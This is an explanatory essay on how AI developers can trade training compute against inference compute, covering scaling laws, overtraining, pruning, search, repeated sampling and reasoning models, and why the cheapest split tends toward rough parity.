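# Splitting compute between training and inference: the argument for rough parity

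## How training compute can replace inference compute, and the reverse

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and its developer pays for computation at two stages, training and inference. In training, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until its predictions are good. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. To a considerable extent, a developer can substitute one for the other. A smaller model trained for longer can match the quality of a larger one and costs less to run, while a model with less training can reach the same quality if it uses more computation for each question. In the Epoch AI essay *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, Ege Erdil argues that the cheapest mix uses comparable amounts of computation for each.

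### What a token costs

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a model with N parameters performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 2N floating-point operations (FLOP). This is called a forward pass, and inference consists only of forward passes. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. The backward pass takes about 4N FLOP, twice as many as the forward pass, because it computes derivatives for both the parameters and the signals between layers. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token, about three times as many as inference.

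A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's size and its training data to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The best-known one comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained over 400 language models. For N parameters and D training tokens it reads

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where E is a floor that no model gets below, the second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. The fitted exponents a and b are about 0.34 and 0.28. For a fixed training budget, the lowest loss comes from increasing size and data at equal rates. Hoffmann's team trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and as Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling* notes, the law has carried that model's name ever since. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. But many pairs of N and D give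 the same loss, and the Chinchilla ratio only picks out the pair that is cheapest to train.

Whether that pair also uses the least compute overall depends on how much the model is used. In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, an Epoch AI report, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) distinguish the compute for a single inference from the compute for all inferences over a model's life. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP for one forward pass, so training it took as much compute as a trillion passes. Their rule of thumb is that a forward pass takes about the square root of the training compute. This follows from the Chinchilla ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. Training a model with N parameters then takes 6N × 20N = 120N² FLOP, and a forward pass takes 2N, which is the square root of that to within a factor of about five.

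Over a model's lifetime, inference can easily use more compute than training. Suppose 300 million people each send one query a day for a year, and each query uses 1,000 tokens. That makes about 110 trillion forward passes. A model of GPT-3's size, trained at the Chinchilla ratio, needs 3.5 trillion training tokens, each of which takes as much compute as three forward passes. Inference then uses about ten times as much compute as training, so the developer has good reason to look for a smaller model.

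### How far an exchange goes

For each technique, Villalobos and Atkinson traced curves of constant performance, with training compute on one axis and the inference compute for a single use on the other, both in orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten). The slope of such a curve is the marginal exchange rate. They counted an exchange as efficient while the rate stayed better than 6 to 1, meaning that cutting one side by a further 0.1 OOM requires adding less than 0.6 OOM to the other. A technique's span is the stretch of the curve that meets this condition. A limit is needed because the exchange rate always worsens eventually. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* puts the usable range at "often a few orders of magnitude".

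The 6-to-1 cut-off is a convention, and for overtraining the choice of cut-off affects training compute more than inference compute. Overtraining means training a smaller model on more data than the Chinchilla ratio prescribes, so that the data term of the scaling law falls by as much as the size term rises and the loss stays the same. If we start from the point that minimizes training compute under Chinchilla's formula, the marginal rate reaches 6 to 1 when the model is between a sixth and a seventh of its original size and is trained on about a hundred times the data. At that point, training compute has risen by 1.2 OOM and inference compute has fallen by 0.8. Villalobos and Atkinson report 1.2 and 0.7. With a 2-to-1 cut-off, the same formula gives only 0.4 OOM of extra training but still saves 0.6 OOM of inference, so the last 0.2 OOM of inference savings takes another 0.8 OOM of training.

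Their summary also gives a rounder figure: 2 OOM of extra training saves 1 OOM of inference at Chinchilla's level of performance. This figure can only be rough, because past the cut-off, saving another 0.3 OOM of inference would take at least 1.8 OOM of extra training.

### Smaller models

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much compute overtraining saves for a given inference demand. For example, a developer might plan a 13-billion-parameter model and expect users to run 2 trillion tokens through it over its lifetime. At the Chinchilla optimum, the model needs 577 billion training tokens, and training takes 4.5 × 10²² FLOP. Serving the 2 trillion tokens takes another 5.2 × 10²², for a total of 9.7 × 10²².

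A 7-billion-parameter model can reach the same loss, but by Chinchilla's formula it needs about 1.24 trillion training tokens. Training compute rises to 5.2 × 10²² FLOP and inference compute falls to 2.8 × 10²², for a total of 8.0 × 10²². This saves 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 17%. The inference savings exceed the extra training compute after about 600 billion tokens of use. Training compute rises by 0.06 OOM while inference compute falls by 0.27 OOM, a far better rate than the average over the whole span, because 7 billion parameters is still close to the starting point.

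This estimate needs two corrections, which work in opposite directions. First, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models at ratios from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The models kept improving at every ratio, but a law fitted only to ordinary ratios overestimated how much the extra data would help, so a heavily overtrained model needs more data than the formula suggests. Second, a FLOP often costs more in dollars in inference than in training, because chips typically reach 40–60% of their peak speed in training and can drop to about 1% when they generate output one token at a time. For a demand of 2 trillion tokens, a Chinchilla-style 70-billion-parameter model uses only 1.3% more FLOP than the compute-optimal model of equal quality, yet it costs 36% more than the model that is cheapest in dollars. All this assumes that the developer can forecast demand before training starts. Developers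 have nonetheless moved far toward training smaller models on more data. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, close to 1,900 per parameter.

Pruning also produces a smaller model, but it starts from a large one. The developer trains the large model, removes the weights, channels or layers that contribute least to its output, and trains the rest a little longer to recover lost performance. Performance holds up because a large network has redundant parts, and the remaining weights keep much of what the original model learned. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that pruning can trade about one order of magnitude of extra training compute for a reduction of about one order of magnitude in inference compute, and that this range grows slightly with scale.

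How much pruning helps depends on whether the developer has to train the larger parent model first. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, cut it roughly in half by several methods, and retrained the result on 50 billion more. They compared it with a model of the same final shape that started from random weights. When both models were trained on 50 billion tokens after that point, the pruned model did better with every method, although in further tests its advantage disappeared once about 81% of the parameters were removed. When the randomly initialized model was trained on 250 billion tokens, the same total as the pruned model and its parent, the results were nearly even for the four methods that remove whole components. Each approach had the higher average accuracy in two cases.

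That second comparison matches tokens, not FLOP. By the 6N rule, training the parent took nearly twice as much compute per token, so training the small model directly took about 40% less compute. Removing scattered individual weights mostly preserved a lead of about a point, but it brings little speed-up on ordinary hardware. So pruning is most useful to someone who already has a good large model and wants one that takes less compute to run.

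### More computation per query

The remaining techniques run the network more times without changing it. Monte Carlo tree search comes from game-playing programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero. A neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and the search follows the promising moves several steps ahead before choosing one. The network has to run again for each position the search examines. The network also learns from games in which search has improved its moves, so with more training it can do some of the work that search would otherwise repeat at every turn.

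Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the exchange in Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks and, on the 9 × 9 board, let selected ones search between 1 and 512 positions per move. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the compute needed to play equally well by a factor of about fifteen, until the search had shrunk to a single position. Jones had expected that improving play would take much less compute through search than through training. Jones's explanation is that search has to improve only one decision, whereas training has to improve the network over all the positions it may meet. Villalobos and Atkinson put the span of this technique at 1.6 orders of magnitude in both training and inference compute, collapsing suddenly towards zero as play becomes perfect.

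Repeated sampling is a cruder method, in which the developer has the model generate many answers to the same question and keeps the best. If a single answer is right with probability p, at least one of k independent answers is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, a measure known as pass@k. A model that succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts. The extra answers help only if there is a way to identify the right one.

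AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, shows that training compute and inference compute can each replace the other. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), the system generates up to a million candidate programs per problem, discards more than 99% of them because they fail the example tests, groups the rest by behaviour and submits ten. The largest model solved 21.0% of the validation problems with a thousand samples and 34.2% with a million. Without the filter, extra samples brought no improvement, and even with filtering and grouping the results stayed well below what a perfect selector would have achieved. The solve rate rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples, and also to the logarithm of training compute, so a given improvement can come from increasing either one by a certain number of orders of magnitude.

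According to Villalobos and Atkinson, 1.45 orders of magnitude (OOM) of inference compute can replace 1 OOM of training compute when answers are hard to check. When checking is easy and failed attempts do no harm, as with formal proofs or programs that must pass automatic tests, 6 OOM of inference can replace 3 OOM of training. They did not expect many economically important tasks to meet these conditions, but mentioned hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

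The last technique is chain of thought, in which the user instructs the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Each extra token takes another 2N FLOP, but the model can spread a problem over many passes and build on its earlier steps. Villalobos and Atkinson could not assign a span because in 2023, before reasoning models provided a continuous range, people either used the technique or did not.

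Epoch AI reproduces the full set of estimates:

| Technique | Span in training (OOM) | Span in inference (OOM) | Effect of larger scale | Position of models in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 | 0.7 | None | Minimal training compute |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | Span drops to zero near perfect performance | Mixed |
| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 | Span grows slightly; returns to training increase | Minimal training compute |
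| Repeated sampling, cheap verification | 3 | 6 | Span grows | Minimal inference compute |
| Repeated sampling, expensive verification | 1 | 1.45 | None | Minimal inference compute |
| Chain of thought | not available | not available | Unknown | Minimal inference compute |

### Combining techniques

Combining techniques usually gives a smaller span than the sum of their separate spans, which would let a developer move compute across five or six OOM. Villalobos and Atkinson found at least one pair whose effects added in full, but they regarded it as a special case. Techniques that work by the same mechanism interfere with each other. Overtraining and pruning both save inference compute by reducing the number of parameters, so an overtrained model has few spare parameters left to prune. Overtraining and tree search have little in common and combine well. Because a third technique usually adds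 little, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that combinations save 2 to 3 OOM, or 6 or more where verification takes little compute.

In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested overtraining combined with repeated sampling. They fixed one compute budget for training and another for inference, then looked for the model size with the best pass@k, given that a smaller model can generate more samples with the same compute. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9%. The best model near the Chinchilla ratio had 455 million parameters and scored 27.3%. The inference budget allowed about 27 samples from the small model and two from the large one. Overtrained models scored higher on all eight tasks.

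Roberts and colleagues held training compute constant, whereas AlphaCode's larger models received more of it than its smaller ones. That difference may explain why AlphaCode's larger models eventually won even at equal sampling compute, which seems to contradict Roberts and colleagues' finding. Their models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and pass@k assumes a perfect check on the answers, so their results are weak evidence about tasks where answers are hard to check.

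How much a model can gain from combining these techniques depends on where it already sits on the tradeoff between training and inference compute. GPT-3 and Chinchilla sat near the middle. Their developers had not overtrained or pruned them, which would have reduced inference compute, and did not run them with search or chain of thought, which would have made them more capable. Villalobos and Atkinson expected GPT-4 and its successors to be closer to the low-inference end, because a company that serves millions of users has a strong incentive to make each query cheap. They inferred that companies could run more capable and more expensive versions of the models they sold, for internal use or for a few customers. On at least some tasks, such a version might match a model trained with 2 OOM more compute, about the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. In 2023 this argument rested on incentives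 and measured exchange rates, and nobody outside the companies could observe whether they were running such versions.

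## Why the cheapest mix is close to half and half

Erdil's argument began with an apparent coincidence, that a year of OpenAI's inference took about as much compute as one large training run. In February 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. In an Epoch AI essay later that year, Erdil treated these as tokens, which makes about 36 trillion a year. Developers at the time trained large models on around 10 trillion tokens. Training takes three times as much compute per token as inference, so one such run takes as much compute as 30 trillion tokens of inference. OpenAI's inference for a year would then have needed about 1.2 times the compute of a large training run.

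The estimate is rough. Altman's post, quoted in the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Generating About 100 Billion Words Per Day* (2024), gave the figure in words, and converting at about four tokens to three words makes the ratio 1.6. The figure also leaves out users' prompts, which the model also processes. Still, the two quantities were surprisingly close, given that one depends on how much people use a product and the other on how large a training run the company pays for.

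Erdil's explanation is that a developer can reduce its total compute by bringing the amounts it uses for training and inference closer together. Suppose it uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) for training and 100 for inference, and that using ten times as much for training would let it use a tenth as much for inference at the same performance. It would then use 10 for each, and its total would fall from 101 zettaFLOP to 20.

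### The formula

Let T be the compute for training a model and I the compute for all queries over its lifetime. Suppose β orders of magnitude of extra training compute reduce inference compute by α orders of magnitude at constant performance. The 2023 spans measure inference compute for a single query, but if the number of queries is fixed, a tenfold reduction per query also reduces the total tenfold.

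Starting from a mix (T, I), the developer can reach other mixes with the same performance by moving along the curve. After a move of size t towards more training, total compute is

C(t) = 10ᵝᵗ × T + 10⁻ᵅᵗ × I

If the starting mix was already the cheapest, a small move in either direction saves nothing, so the derivative at t = 0 must be zero:

ln(10) × (βT − αI) = 0, and therefore αI = βT

Both terms of C(t) curve upwards, so this point is a minimum. Rearranging shows that training takes α/(α + β) of all compute and inference takes β/(α + β). At a one-to-one rate, 1% more training saves 1% of inference. The compute added equals the compute saved only when the two totals are equal, so an even split uses the least compute.

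Erdil checks the rule on a budget of 300 zettaFLOP, with 1 OOM of training worth 2 OOM of inference, so the rule assigns two thirds to training. A developer that starts with 150 on each side can add 0.1 OOM of training and remove 0.2 OOM of inference, which lowers the total to about 283. The same move from the rule's split of 200 and 100 raises the total to about 315. The first move ends almost exactly at the best split, with 189 zettaFLOP for training and 95 for inference.

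### Average rates and local rates

Erdil rounds the 2023 spans to one for one. With the unrounded spans, the formula gives a training share of 37% for overtraining, 50% for pruning and tree search, and 59% for repeated sampling when answers are hard to check, or 67% when they are easy to check. In Jones's experiments with Hex, ten times more training replaced about fifteen times more search, which gives a share of 54%. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that, on current margins, 1 OOM of inference often improves performance as much as 0.5 to 1 OOM of pre-training, which would put the share between 50% and 67%. That estimate draws on Jones and on Villalobos and Atkinson, so it adds no independent evidence.

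A span, however, gives the average rate over a stretch of the curve, while the formula needs the rate at the developer's own position. Erdil makes this point in a footnote and counts it in the argument's favour, since the trade-off then only has to hold near the current mix and not over many OOM. But the spans only guarantee that the local rate is better than 6 to 1 in either direction. Training's share of compute could therefore be anywhere from 14%, if 6 OOM of training save 1 OOM of inference, to 86%, if 1 OOM of training saves 6 OOM of inference.

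With overtraining, the local rate varies a lot. Near the Chinchilla ratio, the first savings on inference take almost no extra training, and each further saving takes more than the last. For the 7-billion-parameter model that replaced a 13-billion one in the earlier example, Chinchilla's formula gives a local rate of about 1.9 OOM of inference for 1 OOM of training, so the rule puts 65% of compute into training, which matches the model's split. Using the average rate over the span would have given 37%.

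The return on extra inference can also depend on how much training the model has had. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyses a simple linear model in which more training makes each additional attempt at inference more effective, up to a limit. Until training reaches that limit, a developer who assumes a fixed return on attempts will train too little.

### What a wrong split costs

At a one-to-one rate, performance stays constant as long as the product T × I does. If one side is r times as large as the other, total compute exceeds the minimum by a factor of (r + 1)/(2√r). Erdil plots curves of this kind without stating percentages, but the formula supplies them:

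| Split | Extra compute compared with an equal split |
|---|---|
| 2:1 | 6% |
| 3:1 | 15% |
| 10:1 | 74% |
| 100:1 | 405% |

A developer that is off by a factor of two or three therefore loses little, and a deadline or a shortage of chips could easily matter more than a 15% saving. Misjudging the exchange rate also does little harm. In the 300-zettaFLOP case, splitting the budget evenly when the true rate was 2 to 1 wasted less than 6%.

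So the argument is good at ruling out extreme splits but poor at predicting an exact half. Erdil's own conclusion is about orders of magnitude. With β at 1, α would have to be below 0.1 or above 10 for training and inference to differ by a factor of ten, and nothing in the 2023 table is close to either value. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites Erdil for a stronger claim, that any model's lifetime inference compute is generally within one order of magnitude of its training compute. Erdil derived what a cost-minimizing developer would do and compared it with a rough total for one company, but did not measure the split across models.

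### Why the number of queries drops out

The formula contains no term for demand, although a popular model obviously needs more inference than an unpopular one. The reason is that the developer adjusts the model to the demand it expects. Let Q be the number of queries and i the compute for each. At a one-to-one rate, constant performance means that T × i equals some constant k, so total compute is

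T + Qk/T

Total compute is lowest when training compute T = √(Qk). Total inference is then also √(Qk), and compute per query is √(k/Q). If demand rises a hundredfold, the developer uses ten times as much compute for training and a tenth as much for each query. Total inference therefore also rises tenfold, and the ratio of training to inference stays the same.

Demand has grown by about that much. *Output per frontier AI model* reports that Altman said in December 2025 that an AI company might be generating on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day. But models also improved greatly over those two years, so the calculation does not describe how companies used their compute.

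Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* expresses the same relationship in terms of output. Doubling inference compute doubles output because the developer can run twice as many copies of the model. If the exchange rate between training and inference is constant, output is proportional to I × Tᶜ, where I is inference compute, T is training compute, and c is the number of orders of magnitude (OOM) of inference that 1 OOM of training saves. The cheapest mix for any level of output is then T = cI. If c = 1, doubling both T and I quadruples output.

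This argument depends on a constant exchange rate between training and inference compute. If overtraining is the only way to trade one for the other, the rate worsens as the model shrinks, so demand does affect the split. The calculation below, which is not Erdil's, uses Chinchilla's formula to find the model that matches the quality of the 13-billion-parameter model with the least total compute at each of three levels of demand.

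| Lifetime demand (tokens) | Parameters | Training tokens | Training share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | 7 billion | 1.2 trillion | 65% |
| 20 trillion | 3.8 billion | 4.1 trillion | 38% |
| 200 trillion | 2.5 billion | 18 trillion | 22% |

The last row overstates how small the model can get, since Sardana and colleagues found that a scaling law fitted to ordinary token-to-parameter ratios overestimates the benefit of very heavy overtraining. Even so, a hundredfold rise in demand moves the split only from about 2:1 in favour of training to less than 4:1 in favour of inference. A developer with several techniques would probably stay closer to parity, because it could prune the model or sample less once overtraining became inefficient.

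### From lowest cost to highest profit

Companies presumably try to maximize profit, which means producing whatever quality and volume of answers they choose to sell at the lowest cost. Customers pay for the quality and number of answers, regardless of how the developer divided its compute. Two mixes that deliver the same quality and volume therefore bring in the same revenue, and the cheaper one is more profitable.

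*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) proves a version of this for a company that chooses its model's size, its training data and the number of tokens it sells. If the model has more parameters than are useful for the amount of data it is trained on, the company can cut costs by removing the excess, without losing revenue, so the original choice cannot have been the most profitable. The same holds for excess data.

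Their model does not produce parity, however, because it treats parameters and data as perfect complements. A company therefore cannot make up for a smaller model by training it longer, which is the tradeoff Erdil relies on. Their model also assumes a monopoly. Competition would change the quality and volume a company chooses, but the company would still want to produce them cheaply.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a different reason for a roughly equal split on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He assumed that a model improves with the logarithm of the compute spent on it. Raising training's share of a company's compute from 50% to 70% would then provide 1.4 times as much training compute but only a slightly better model, and the money might earn more if spent on serving customers. But a company that stopped training would soon lose its customers to better models. Amodei concluded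 that the share should be neither 5% nor 95%, and used 50% as a simplified figure. He did not hold quality constant, and he included research in general in "training", so his argument supports a balanced budget but does not confirm Erdil's exchange rate.

### When the trade-off runs out

Erdil thought the most plausible way for the conclusion to be wrong was for the trade-off between training and inference to reach a limit. Once a developer has taken every technique for reducing inference as far as it will go, more demand increases inference compute but not training compute. Suppose the trade-off stopped after half an order of magnitude in the example with 1 zettaFLOP of training and 100 of inference. The developer would then use 3.2 for training and 32 for inference. Total compute would fall by about two thirds, but inference would still use ten times as much as training.

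How soon this happens depends on the width of the span. At a one-to-one rate, 1 OOM of span covers a hundredfold increase in demand, because training compute rises tenfold while compute per query falls tenfold. The 2 to 3 OOM that Villalobos and Atkinson expected from combined techniques would cover a ten-thousandfold to millionfold increase. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, demand would use up 1 OOM of span in two years if performance stayed the same.

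New techniques can extend the range, as Erdil also pointed out. *Train Once, Deploy Many* lists distillation, which was not in the 2023 table. In distillation, the developer trains a small model on the outputs of a more capable one, using more compute for training to save compute on inference.

### When demand is uncertain

A developer has to choose T before it knows Q. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) analyze this problem for a company choosing between two models of equal quality, one of which costs more to train and less to run. Lifetime cost is the training cost plus a fixed cost for each token served, so the expected cost depends only on average demand. A risk-neutral company, one that cares only about the average outcome, can therefore choose as if demand were certain to equal its average. The probability that the extra training will pay off, however, depends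 on the whole distribution of demand.

In Erdil's model, the developer therefore plans for parity at the demand it expects on average, and the actual split depends on how wrong the forecast was. If demand is three times the forecast, inference takes three times as much compute as training, and total compute is 15% higher than with perfect foresight. If demand is ten times the forecast, the excess is 74%. These figures match the earlier table because a wrong forecast leaves the developer with the wrong split.

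Companies are unlikely to be risk-neutral when the sums are large enough to ruin them. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei saying that if Anthropic bought a trillion dollars' worth of compute a year and revenue was only 800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Companies also order data centres a year or two ahead. On the podcast, Amodei described a company that pays for $100 billion of compute and plans to use half for inference. If customers want less than that, the remainder goes to research, and if they want more, research shrinks. So for a year or two the split can depend mostly on forecasting errors.

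### Dollars and FLOP

The formula minimizes FLOP, which is the same as minimizing cost only if a FLOP costs the same in training and in inference. If the prices are p for training and q for inference, the developer minimizes pT + qI along the same curve, and the condition becomes

αqI = βpT

The share of spending that goes to training is still α/(α + β), because multiplying all inference by a fixed price does not change how many orders of magnitude of inference a given amount of training saves. The price does change the split in FLOP. At a one-to-one exchange rate, if a FLOP costs three times as much in inference as in training, the developer spends the same amount of money on each, but three quarters of its FLOP go to training.

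Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read data from its memory, is one reason for such a difference. A model processes all of a prompt's tokens at once, and the speed of the arithmetic limits how fast it can do this. It generates its answer one token at a time, and the chips have to read the model's weights from memory again at each step. Epoch AI calculates that Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, requires reading 500 gigabytes per step, whether the step serves one user or several hundred. With few users, the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Serving many users at once produces more tokens for each reading of the weights, but the chips also have to read stored data about each user's conversation, which grows with the number of users and the length of the text.

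The price difference can therefore be small or very large. At the lowest utilization that Sardana and colleagues give for generating text, an inference FLOP would cost about fifty times as much as a training FLOP. Equal spending would then buy fifty times as many FLOP for training as for inference, which is far outside Erdil's range if we count in FLOP. Large services that process long prompts and handle many users' requests together should be much closer to training efficiency.

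Erdil mentions that developers pay for training first and for inference later, when chips are cheaper, which has the opposite effect. Hao and Merrill use an estimate that a dollar buys 1.37 times as much compute each year, so a FLOP costs about 27% less after a year. Hardware is also changing the relative price of training and inference. An analysis in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) found that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

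OpenAI's ratio of 1.2 was also a ratio of FLOP. If an inference FLOP cost three times as much as a training FLOP in 2024, the company's inference would have cost about 3.6 times as much as a large training run.

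## What reasoning models did to the exchange rate

Chain of thought had no span in the 2023 estimates, but it became adjustable after September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. Such a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained o1 to do this with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that succeeded more likely. A model trained this way can make good use of far more tokens, and its developer or user can choose how many it gets, and therefore how much inference compute each query uses.

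The amount of compute used at inference can vary widely. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reads from OpenAI's chart that a hundredfold increase in o1's inference compute raised its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%. In his essay for Forethought, Ord notes that OpenAI later showed o1's successor, o3, using 10,000 times as much compute as the small model o1-mini.

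Most of the first reasoning models' gains also came from longer reasoning. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model that he took to be its base. On a set of hard mathematics problems, RL added 6 percentage points when both models used the same number of tokens. Reasoning chains up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, or 82% of the total gain. On two other benchmarks, longer reasoning accounted for 63% and 92% of the gain.

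### What RL does to α and β

RL uses training compute, so it has its own exchange rate with inference. From OpenAI's charts, Ord estimates that increasing RL tenfold improves performance about as much as tripling inference, so 1 OOM of RL is worth about 0.5 OOM of inference. That is a poor rate, but RL started from a very small base. Increasing RL from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute (the compute for the first stage, when the model learns to predict text) hardly changes total training compute. The table applies Ord's rate to successive tenfold increases.

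| RL compute relative to pre-training | Growth in total training compute | OOM of inference saved per OOM of training |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09 times | 13 |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8 times | 1.9 |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 times | 0.7 |

For a year or two after o1, extra training saved companies with many users more inference compute than it used, and the mix that minimized total compute included much more RL than companies had done. If 1% more RL saves 0.5% of lifetime inference, a developer should add RL until its RL compute is half its lifetime inference compute. If 1% more pre-training saves 1% of inference, and the gains from the two stages combine independently, total training compute should be 1.5 times inference compute, or 60% of the two combined.

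Ord assumes a better rate for pre-training, with 100 times as much training worth 1,000 times as much inference, and cites Jones and Epoch AI. That is 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of training, close to Epoch AI's figure of 1.45 for answers that are hard to check. Jones equates a tenfold increase in training with a fifteenfold increase in inference, so 100 times as much training would be worth only about 225 times as much inference.

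### Exchange rates measured since 2024

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated the rate in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* from public results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute, averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use, and found how many tokens each group needed to score 70%. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300.

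The two counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 OOM. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 OOM, or a factor of 25, but the appendix derives that figure from the same two counts, so 1.16 OOM is the better figure.

Even 1.16 is uncertain, for reasons that matter more than this discrepancy. Each group of models spans half an OOM of training compute, so the true gap between the groups could be 0.5 to 1.5 OOM, and the rate 0.8 to 2.3. The rate also measures inference in tokens, and the models with more training would use about three times as much compute per token, by the rule that a forward pass takes about the square root of training compute. Measured in FLOP, the saving would be only about 0.66 OOM, and training's share of the mix that minimizes total compute would be 40% instead of 54%. Finally, the models come from different companies and years. If those with more training compute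 are also newer and better designed, some of the apparent benefit of compute comes from better methods.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a cleaner comparison because they belong to the same family and were released on the same day. The larger model had nine times the training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as much per additional token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder benchmarks, although each model's gain per token was calculated from only two settings, low and high effort.

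*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) compares versions of one 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2, saved at different stages of training. The researchers made each version reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" to its output, then counted the words it needed to solve a given number of mathematics problems containing planted errors. Later versions needed fewer words. Because every version had the same number of parameters, differences in compute per token cannot explain the result.

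On some tasks, the extra inference compute that reasoning models use doesn't save any training compute. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares ordinary models with models trained to imitate another model's reasoning. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter ordinary model matched a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model while using a fifth of the training compute. The reasoning models' answers were also 10 to 15 times as long, so the smaller model probably used more compute at both stages. On open-ended tasks, where their answers were about seven times as long, reasoning models came close to the best available efficiency and sometimes reached it. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also predicts differences between tasks. In its mathematical model, extra inference beats extra training when the task is easy enough and the system can judge its own candidate answers well, and the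 advantage shrinks as tasks become harder.

Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, reviewed this literature up to September 2026 and concluded that it does not establish a common exponent or a single best balance between model size and inference. Emadi also found that studies often differ from real services. Many studies report pass@k, although a user receives only one answer, and some leave out the compute used to train the verifier that picks it. Both practices make inference look like a better substitute for training than it is. Not all the published rates are independent. For instance, the economic model *GATE* (2025) uses 1 to 2 OOM of inference per OOM of training, but takes this range from Villalobos and Atkinson.

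### Training a model for repeated sampling

If the developer knows in advance that it will use a lot of inference per query, it should train a different model. Roberts and colleagues worked out which one for repeated sampling. Their Train-to-Test scaling laws count 6ND FLOP for training a model with N parameters on D tokens, and 2Nk for drawing k samples, treating each sample as one forward pass. They fitted the laws to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on roughly 50 million to 120 billion tokens. One version of the law adds a term for samples to Chinchilla's formula:

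L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + G/kᵍ

where L now measures how often all k samples fail, and G and g describe how quickly more samples help.

With both budgets fixed, halving N lets the developer double both D and k. A smaller model therefore improves two terms and worsens one. In Chinchilla's formula it improves only one, so the new law recommends smaller models trained on more data than Chinchilla's does. A second version of the law, which predicts the success rate directly, recommended even heavier overtraining. To check the extrapolation, Roberts and colleagues fitted both versions to 85 conventionally trained models and predicted the results of 21 overtrained ones. The average errors were 2.8% and 8.4%, and both versions predicted somewhat better results than the models achieved.

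The overtrained models kept their advantage after fine-tuning on specific tasks, although the optimal amount of overtraining under the laws was then somewhat lower. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the best overtrained model scored 56.1% after fine-tuning and the best Chinchilla-style model scored 29.0%. When fine-tuning targeted only the answers, the scores were 66.8% and 57.6%.

The laws cap training and inference compute separately, so they determine the best model for a given split, but not the best split. They also count inference for only one query. In the main comparison, the training budget was 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the budget per query was 2 × 10⁹ FLOP, so lifetime inference would equal training after about 13 billion queries. To find the split that uses the least total compute, a developer would have to multiply 2Nk by the expected number of queries, add training compute, and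 minimize the sum.

### Costs that recur with every query

Ord sees the main difference between training and inference compute as who pays and how often. The first reasoning models needed perhaps 1% more training compute than their base models, but their best results took about 30 times as much inference. A company can spread a training cost over all its users, but it pays for inference with every query, so selling more does not spread that cost. Ord also doubts that more training can replace the extra inference. He estimates that matching the gain between successive GPT generations would take a million times as much RL. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that RL for Grok 4 had already reached the level of pre-training.

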